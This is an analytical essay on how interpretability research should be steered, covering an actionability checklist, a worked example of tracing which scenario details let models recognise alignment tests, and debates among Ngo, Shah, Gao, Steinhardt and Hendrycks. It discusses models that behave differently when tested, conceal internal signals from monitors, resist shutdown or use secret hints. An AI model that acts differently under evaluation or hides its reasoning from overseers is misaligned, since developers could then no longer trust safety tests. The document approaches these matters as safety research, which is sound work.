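In 2026, Orgad, Barez and colleagues, in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, published a checklist for researchers who want their work to have practical effects:

1. Define a specific problem that the work should eventually solve.
2. Identify the audience, such as developers, clinicians or policymakers.
3. Propose concrete actions that the findings make possible.
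4. Carry out the action, where possible, and measure its effects.
5. Use large models and realistic data.
6. Check that the result beats standard baselines, holds in other settings, leaves unrelated abilities intact and is useful to its audience.

They use "action" to mean a decision that people would not have made without the finding and that has some purpose outside interpretability. This excludes a paper that says its results "could inform safety research" without naming a decision. It also excludes a paper that explains a fault developers were about to fix anyway, since they would have made the same decision without it.

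The checklist is consistent with Google DeepMind's advice about simple methods. Orgad and colleagues criticise researchers for comparing interpretability methods only with one another, and cite a benchmark on which prompting and fine-tuning often steered models better. The checklist also covers who will use a result and what they will do differently, whereas a North Star in the DeepMind procedure describes only a goal. But it has no step for checking whether a finding will still hold for future models. Its goals are also broader than safety and include making models perform better.

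Orgad and colleagues don't expect every project to meet these standards immediately. They value exploratory work that proposes no action, such as an early account of how transformers store facts, which others later used to develop methods for editing those facts. For an exploratory project, the checklist is probably most useful at the end of the time-box, when the researcher has something to apply it to.

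### An account for an invented project

Suppose a researcher wants to find out which details of an alignment test let a model recognize it as a test. These might be a company's implausible name, or incriminating emails that are too easy to find. The researcher plans to find the sentences in the model's chain of thought that raise the possibility of a test, and use resampling to trace them to a particular detail. The numbers below are invented.

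| Part of the account | What the researcher writes |
|---|---|
| User | The team that writes a developer's alignment tests |
| Decision | Which details to rewrite before the next audit |
| North Star | Future models behave in tests as they would in real use |
| Assumption 1 | Developers will still test models with written scenarios |
| Assumption 2 | Particular details will give those scenarios away |
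| Assumption 3 | Models will write down their suspicions |
| Proxy task | In each of 40 new scenarios, pick one detail to replace; it counts if misbehaviour changes by at least 10 percentage points |
| Strongest simple baseline | An AI agent that edits the scenario and reruns it, with the same number of runs |
| Reason to stop | After two weeks, the method succeeds in fewer than 8 more scenarios than the baseline |

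The proxy task measures misbehaviour because a new detail might stop the model from mentioning a test without changing its behaviour. Someone could also cheat at this task unintentionally, by replacing a detail with one that makes misbehaviour more tempting instead of making the scenario more believable. Two people who haven't seen the results should therefore check that each replacement leaves the model's incentives the same.

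The baseline is deliberately strong because Karvonen and colleagues found that an agent could investigate odd behaviour by editing prompts for a dollar or two, so a test-writing team may not need interpretability for this. Requiring a lead of 8 makes luck a less likely explanation. If the two approaches were equally good, and one succeeded and the other failed in 20 of the scenarios, the new method would lead by at least 8 only about 6% of the time.

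Most importantly, the researcher writes all this before seeing any results, because a lead of 5 might look encouraging after two weeks of work.

### When an assumption fails

Suppose the method succeeds in 25 scenarios and the baseline in 15, so the project continues. Then a new open model comes out that mentions a test in only 3% of runs, although replacing details still changes its behaviour. The method now finds the right detail in 11 scenarios and the baseline in 16, so assumption 3 has failed.

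The rest of the account still holds. The test writers have the same decision to make, and details still reveal that a scenario is a test. The researcher could therefore replace the failed assumption with another, that suspicion leaves a pattern in the activations even when the model doesn't write it down. The researcher would then train a probe for evaluation awareness, remove one detail at a time, and see which removal lowers the probe's reading most. An honest revision would keep the baseline and the required lead of 8, use 40 new scenarios, and allow two more weeks. If the probe also fails, the project ends.

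If Assumption 1 had failed instead, a better method would not help. A developer that had stopped using written scenarios and tested models only on copies of real work would have no details to rewrite. The researcher should then stop, even if the method worked perfectly.

The researcher could easily rescue the project in less honest ways. They could lower the required lead to 3, or test only older models that still write down their suspicions. They could also redefine the project as a study of how models express suspicion, which might someday help with model psychology. Any of these could be reasonable in other circumstances. For example, if developers will keep using the older models for years, a method that works only on those models would still be useful.

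Researchers can honestly change their account of why a project matters. Obeso and Ferrando's work turned out to matter for a different reason than they first intended, but their features also had to pass a test they had not used in the search. A new account of a failed project should likewise name a user and include a prediction that could fail on fresh data. The researcher should also ask whether someone who had not already spent a month on the project would choose it now over the alternatives. The time already spent is not a reason to continue, although the skills and code from it may make the next step easier.

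However the researcher revises the account, they should keep the original and tell the test writers that tracing written suspicions failed on the new model, because the writers may be relying on the chain of thought to judge whether their scenarios are believable.

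## The case for following curiosity or seeking full understanding

Writing down in advance how a project will help makes sense only if researchers can predict this reasonably well. Richard Ngo, a safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, doubts they can when it matters most. Others accept that research needs clear tests but think it should aim to understand models fully, or leave that work to AI.

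### Breakthroughs without a theory of change

In a comment on Google DeepMind's pragmatic approach, Ngo objected to its reliance on theories of change and comparative advantage, and to its preference for work that proves useful within about ten years. He thinks that important scientific contributions often come from open-ended curiosity, and that this kind of reasoning steers people away from them. He also gives a version of the claim that he calls provocative, which is that it is nearly impossible to identify a theory of change for the most important breakthroughs beforehand. Newton, for example, could hardly have predicted how mechanics would change the world, especially before he invented it.

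Newton and Darwin are examples of curiosity that succeeded, so they are weak evidence of how often it does. Newton also followed his curiosity into alchemy, with less success. Ngo's argument is also stronger against focused projects than against exploration in a robustly useful setting, where researchers need several plausible ways the work could help but don't have to commit to one. A participant in an earlier debate, *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, suggested a looser standard, that it is enough for work to seem promising and to get some feedback from reality.

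Google DeepMind partly agrees with Ngo. The team thinks the most important insights might come from undirected exploration, and that strict time limits might sacrifice some of them. Its members disagree about how much of this work the field needs, but they agree that some researchers should do it. However, they expect that too many already choose it, because many researchers find it the most appealing kind of work, so they argue that an additional researcher should move towards pragmatism. This argument depends on what other researchers are doing, which the team can only estimate, and it weakens as more people follow the advice.

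The team also sees a trade-off between exploring and exploiting, since a researcher who keeps looking for better ideas has less time to develop the good ones. Someone who has spent months on a hard problem may be close to success or may be wasting their time, and it is hard to tell which. With a time limit, they have to stop and consider the question. They can still spend two weeks on one approach and then try another on the same problem.

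Another commenter proposed exempting projects without a proxy task if the researcher explains why one is hard to find and why the work is worth continuing anyway. This could protect some long-term research, but the commenter warned that such explanations are hard to get right and take others a lot of effort to check.

### Engineering or science

Ngo also complained that a generation of safety researchers had become "marginalist", meaning they no longer aspired to solve misalignment. He later regretted the word because it covered two different complaints, one about people who mainly want political results and one about people who try to make models more aligned through engineering rather than science. He gave two signs of a scientific approach: it could reveal something fundamental about intelligence, and if it works, people will have known in advance that it would.

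Ngo thinks ambitious interpretability was trying to do science in this sense, whereas pragmatic interpretability is nominally engineering and may end up as politics. For example, work on stopping models from acting differently when tested could be a step towards fixing misalignment, but it could also turn into gathering evidence to convince politicians and company leaders.

Rohin Shah replied that the vast majority of progress comes from engineering in Ngo's broad sense, which includes much of what people normally call science, so anyone who thinks engineering can succeed should generally favour it. He gave chain-of-thought monitoring and the interpretability of reasoning models as examples of work that could prevent a catastrophe, though perhaps nobody would know in advance that the problem was solved.

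Shah was surprised that Ngo puts the chance of catastrophe below 50%. Shah thinks the chance of success in a complex situation usually follows an S-shaped curve, so modest improvements matter most when success and failure are both quite likely. On a logistic curve, for example, an improvement that raises the chance of success from 50% to 60% would raise it from 2% to only about 3%. Someone who thinks the situation is far from hopeless should therefore expect engineering to help.

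Shah allowed for exceptions, including the possibility that people can barely tell which changes are improvements. Ngo seems to believe something like this about much of AI safety. If so, his low estimate of the probability of catastrophe is consistent with his doubts about engineering, and the disagreement is about whether researchers can tell if they are helping.

### Confidence that the work does good

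The DeepMind team calls a setting robustly useful if it could help in several ways, whereas Ngo uses "robust" to mean that people can be confident the work does good and not harm. He thinks work is robustly positive only if the researcher is trying to do something principled, and that agent foundations and mechanistic interpretability are roughly the only parts of AI safety that qualify. He isn't sure whether evaluations, most governance work and training on human feedback are good, bad or neither.

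A project can be robust in DeepMind's sense without being robust in Ngo's. For example, suppressing evaluation awareness could help under several theories of change, but it could also make a safety test more convincing and so persuade a developer to release a dangerous model. A researcher who counts only the ways a project might help would miss this risk.

Shah accepts that engineering could do harm, but thinks it substantially reduces risk in expectation. He thinks almost any reasonable AI safety group has at least a 10% chance of making things worse, including groups focused on science, although he considers science less likely to backfire. If Ngo would avoid work that might backfire even when its expected value is good, Shah thinks they disagree about decision theory.

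Mechanistic interpretability also seems unlikely to meet Ngo's standard. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts answers the charge that the field has produced no major innovations. One of his examples is the discovery of induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated patterns. This discovery led to better state-space models, a family of alternatives to the transformer. Potts presents such cases as successes, but someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast could count them as harms.

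Another commenter objected to curiosity on similar grounds, because they thought it had driven most AI progress until commercial motives took over. Ngo answered that early AI researchers were trying to understand cognition, and that deep learning researchers put this on hold to optimise measures that were easier to read. He admitted that it is easy to fit history to such a theory afterwards.

### Why understanding might last longer

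Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defends full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He argues that it can distinguish between explanations that predict the same outward behaviour, for example when judging whether a model is scheming. He compares this to debugging software. A programmer who adds print statements gets a few confusing clues from each run, while one who opens a debugger may notice several wrong assumptions at once.

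Gao also expects AGI to look very different from today's systems. He thinks that the better researchers understand why an alignment method works, the more likely it is to keep working or to give a warning before it fails. Anthropic's researchers steered Sonnet 4.5 without knowing how recognising a test led to good behaviour, so they couldn't say in advance which changes in a later model would break the method.

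A commenter on the essay added that pragmatic methods may be useful only up to a point, because once developers use a signal from a model's internals to select or train models, they favour models that hide the signal. Developers who understood the cause of a model's misbehaviour could fix that cause, and it might be harder for models to hide from methods based on that understanding. The commenter still thought pragmatic interpretability was great and mainly wanted the field not to abandon ambitious work.

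Gao also argues that ambitious interpretability does have feedback. Researchers can test an explanation of a feature by using it to predict when the feature will be active, putting the predicted values into the model, and checking whether the model still performs well. They can also measure circuit faithfulness, which is whether the parts of a proposed circuit produce the behaviour. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures devised so far, so researchers use weaker ones and try to work up to the strict ones. Gao thinks the field should give much more credit for rigour, because a more rigorous result often looks no more impressive than an earlier one.

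### From the 2022 circuit to sparse circuits

Mean ablation, a common test of faithfulness, freezes part of a model at its average activation. The circuit is sufficient if the model still does the task when researchers freeze everything outside the circuit, and necessary if performance collapses when they freeze only the circuit.

The choice of average affects how strong the test is. Suppose the task is to close a string in Python code with the right quotation mark. Every prompt for this task has an open string, so an average over those prompts gives the circuit that information. With an average over ordinary training text, the circuit has to compute it. Gao considers this second test slightly stronger, though still weaker than causal scrubbing, which swaps in activations from other inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent.

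Gao measures progress against a 2022 circuit for indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". The circuit has over two dozen attention heads, and the researchers who found it didn't try to explain the MLP layers, the other main component of a transformer. The closest equivalent from Gao's team is probably a circuit that tracks whether a Python variable holds a set or a string.

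| | 2022 circuit | Variable-type circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 Small, which already existed | A sparse model trained for the purpose |
| Size | Over two dozen heads with 64 channels each | 7 channels in 2 heads |
| Average used in ablation | Prompts for the task | Ordinary training text |

The 2022 circuit includes over 1,500 attention channels, so the new one looks more than 200 times smaller. Part of the gap arises because one study counted whole heads and the other counted single channels, and the tasks and models also differ. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) made a better comparison in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained sparse and dense models on Python code, chose one of each that predicted text equally well, and pruned both with the same method. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller on average across their simple tasks.

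In a sparse model, most weights (the numbers that connect its parts) are zero. After each training step, the researchers set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, which left about one weight in 1,000 in their sparsest models. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few places, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes, such as neurons and channels, and 9 connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another detects whether a mark is single or double. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to choose the matching closing mark. The components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so anyone looking for this circuit without knowing the task would have to separate the 9 that matter from the other 32.

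Another circuit led to a successful prediction about the model's behaviour. To decide how many brackets should close a list, the model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. Two open brackets average 0.2 over ten tokens but only 0.02 over 100. The model should therefore mistake a long nested list for a flat one. The unpruned model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is good evidence for the explanation, and it is the kind of test Google DeepMind asks for.

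The results come from very favourable conditions. Gao and colleagues built 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two possible next tokens. They picked three circuits that looked simple and interpreted them by hand, which took about a day each. The sparse models are extremely inefficient to train and run, and the team couldn't scale them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable. The team thinks such models are unlikely ever to reach frontier capabilities.

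The models were also trained from scratch to be easier to interpret, whereas the 2022 researchers had to explain an existing model, GPT-2 Small. Gao guesses that his team can extend the technique to existing models. In a preliminary attempt, the team trains a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. Even if this works, researchers would have to show that the sparse model computes its answers in the same way as the dense one. The faithfulness of the existing circuits is also in dispute. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) cites a post from the same year titled "Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful".

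Gao doesn't expect this technique to reach frontier models by itself. He hopes it could produce a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, the first model in OpenAI's GPT series, and that recurring patterns in that model would show how to build an interpretable GPT-2.

### Is full understanding possible?

One reader replied to Gao's essay by asking what full understanding would mean. If it meant being able to answer any question about a model, a person would have to know every detail the model has learned about the world, which is impossible. A lower standard would be answering one particular question, given plenty of time. But to be certain of the answer, the person would still have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidated it.

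A still weaker goal is to get answers that are much more reliable than pragmatic methods can give, though not certain. The commenter used to be more hopeful about this but now thinks self-repair makes it hard in practice. When researchers disable one component, others may compensate, so the experiment doesn't show what the disabled component normally did. The commenter also wondered why anyone would call this goal ambitious.

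The same commenter likes most of the research programmes that Gao describes. They think many of these programmes are more likely than pragmatic work to carry over to very different AI systems, and want them to be part of the field's research. They mainly object to choosing research by imagining how good a probably impossible result would be. Gao concedes that full understanding may not be possible, but thinks research is about making big bets that would achieve a lot if they succeeded.

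The objection seems right about complete understanding, but it doesn't show that researchers should stop trying to explain larger parts of a model more rigorously. The bracket circuit was useful even though nobody understood the whole network. Another commenter, a mathematician, asked whether each small region of the data might have a good explanation even if no good explanation covers all of it. The sparse circuits don't settle this question, since some nodes in the string circuit kept a single meaning across the training text and others didn't.

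### Training an AI to do the interpreting

Jacob Steinhardt thinks pragmatic and ambitious researchers are both partly right. Pragmatic researchers ground their work in real behaviour, but he thinks they give too little weight to how networks build complicated computations from simpler ones. Ambitious researchers take this structure seriously, but their route to usefulness seems to him very indirect and perhaps impossible. He proposes training an AI assistant to do interpretability, using a task that requires knowledge of another model's internals, such as predicting the effect of disabling certain neurons. The assistant must be designed so that people can extract what it has learned.

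Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, built such an assistant, with Steinhardt as one of the team. It has two parts. An encoder turns each activation into a short list of concepts, and a decoder, which is a language model, uses the lists to answer questions. For an activation a, the encoder computes

a′ = W_emb(TopK(W_enc a + b)).

The encoder uses the matrix W_enc and the numbers b to score each of 32,768 concepts. TopK keeps the 16 highest scores and sets the rest to zero, and W_emb turns the result into a vector that the decoder takes as input. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it has to select concepts that are useful for many questions. People can trace the decoder's answers to a small set of concepts because it has no direct access to the original activations.

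The researchers first trained the encoder and decoder on web text. They split each passage into three stretches of 16 tokens and ran a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on the first two. The encoder received the model's activations from the second stretch, and the decoder had to predict the third. This training needs no human labels, so the data for it are almost unlimited. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained the decoder to answer questions about the Llama model's assumptions about a user, such as whether they were married.

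The decoder had not been trained on age or gender, but it eventually did about as well on these attributes as a similar system that could read the full activations. Performance was poor when a fixed SAE replaced the encoder. The decoder could also detect jailbreaks, and it could reveal that a model had used a secret hint when asking the model directly did not reveal this. However, the restriction to a few concepts reduced performance on some other complex tasks.

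Improvement with scale is central to Steinhardt's case, but the results are less clear on whether the method achieves it. With fewer than 36 million training tokens, the encoder's concepts were easier to interpret than those of SAEs trained on the same data. With more data, SAEs that could use 50 concepts at a time overtook the encoder, and its scores began to level off beyond about 100 million tokens. Huang and colleagues suspect that predicting text may be too easy to keep improving the concepts.

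The short lists of concepts also need interpretation. In one example where the model assumed the user was male, the relevant concepts were described in terms of the names "Jeff" and "Luis". In another, the model refused a harmful request and gave the user's safety as its reason, while the decoder's explanation was legal liability. Concepts related to liability were active, so that explanation is worth investigating, but a concept can be active without causing the refusal. A better test would be to remove those concepts and check whether the model still refuses.

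Steinhardt expects that with enough data and a large enough model, an assistant trained this way would come to understand its subject completely. Even then, people would have only its answers. He suggests rewarding assistants for making claims that people can test. Predicting the effect of editing a prompt could be a suitable training task, since the right answers are easy to obtain and existing tools didn't help anyone make such predictions in a study by Karvonen and colleagues.

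### Does success on tasks crowd out understanding?

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) argues that the pragmatic approach combines the disadvantages of two others. Researchers who work with a model's internals do extra work, but they have to compete on tasks with people who use simpler methods. Projects survive if they beat the simpler methods, whether or not they taught anyone how the model works. Researchers may start by measuring both understanding and success on tasks, but the essay predicts that only task success will end up counting. It argues that they should commit to one or the other.

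In the shutdown study, for example, the DeepMind team stopped once a clearer prompt made Gemini comply, without finding out what in its training had led it to put the maths first. That was sensible, since the team wanted to know whether the behaviour was misaligned. But if every team stops at that point, nobody will study the causes.

The essay's main example is natural language autoencoders, which it predicts will fail on both counts. Nobody can trace a description to a particular part of an activation, and the description may report reasoning that never took place. These weaknesses are real, but researchers learned how serious they are from task-based tests, such as checking whether the descriptions helped anyone predict behaviour.

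A proxy task can also measure understanding directly, as the hidden-goal game and the prediction about long lists do, so projects like these don't have to choose between understanding and metrics as the essay suggests. The essay's concern is more convincing for tasks such as detecting harmful prompts, where a developer needs a good detector but not an explanation of how it works. A team that wants both should judge separately whether a project improved the detector and whether it explained anything, and be willing to continue if it did either.

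### Hendrycks's doubts about the programme

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has a more basic objection, which is that mechanistic interpretability was a poor bet from the start. He says this is why he left interpretability out of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a 2021 research agenda. In a 2025 commentary, he and Laura Hiscott called the programme a "misguided quest". When the DeepMind team announced its change of approach, Hendrycks thanked Nanda for doing so openly but called the outcome "entirely foreseeable". He blamed a culture of "genius worship" around Chris Olah for keeping the approach dominant for so long.

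Hendrycks deserves some credit for being publicly sceptical years before the DeepMind team changed course. But leaving a topic off an agenda is too imprecise a prediction to identify which methods would fail, and the results have been mixed. SAEs disappointed people who hoped for a complete list of a model's concepts, while probes and steering vectors became useful to developers. The DeepMind team's disappointment also doesn't show that better methods for full understanding are impossible, since the sparse circuits are clearly simpler than earlier ones.

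His point about culture could be true even if he is wrong about the science. A field that follows a few admired people may put too many researchers on one uncertain approach. The same could happen with pragmatic interpretability if people adopt it mainly because a prominent team recommends it.

### The factual disagreements behind the dispute

The time available matters most to people who think full understanding is possible but slow. According to Wiblin, Nanda thinks the barriers are too great to overcome before competition pushes companies to deploy human-level or superhuman AI. Amodei thinks interpretability could succeed before models become overwhelmingly powerful. Goodfire's *on optimism for interpretability* expresses more confidence that researchers can build the necessary tools in time, though interpretability is Goodfire's business.

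Even if AGI is 20 years away, Google DeepMind expects research with quick feedback to make more progress for the same effort, because long-term progress usually consists of shorter steps. Someone who disagrees has to believe either that the most important steps give no quick feedback or, like Gao, that ambitious work already has good feedback.

People also disagree about how much of a network is legible. The DeepMind team suspects that networks have some legible structure that explains the main features of their behaviour, along with many messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. If so, researchers can do a lot with the legible part, but they would have to explain the rest as well to understand a network fully. Gao's work raises the possibility that some of the mess comes from how people train models and would disappear with a different method. *Interpretability will not reliably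 find deceptive AI* argues, with low confidence, that human researchers will never make interpretability truly reliable. It makes no forecast about what large numbers of AI researchers could do, which is an important part of some people's case for ambitious work.

Finally, Gao expects AGI to look very different from current models, while the DeepMind team thinks that if AGI comes soon, the first dangerous systems will probably be fairly similar to today's. Similar models would favour pragmatic work, since developers could reuse its methods with small changes. Very different models would make those methods less reliable, but they wouldn't automatically favour Gao's approach, because his sparse models are small transformers in the style of GPT-2. His argument works only if lessons from these models also hold for systems that differ from them far more than today's frontier models do.
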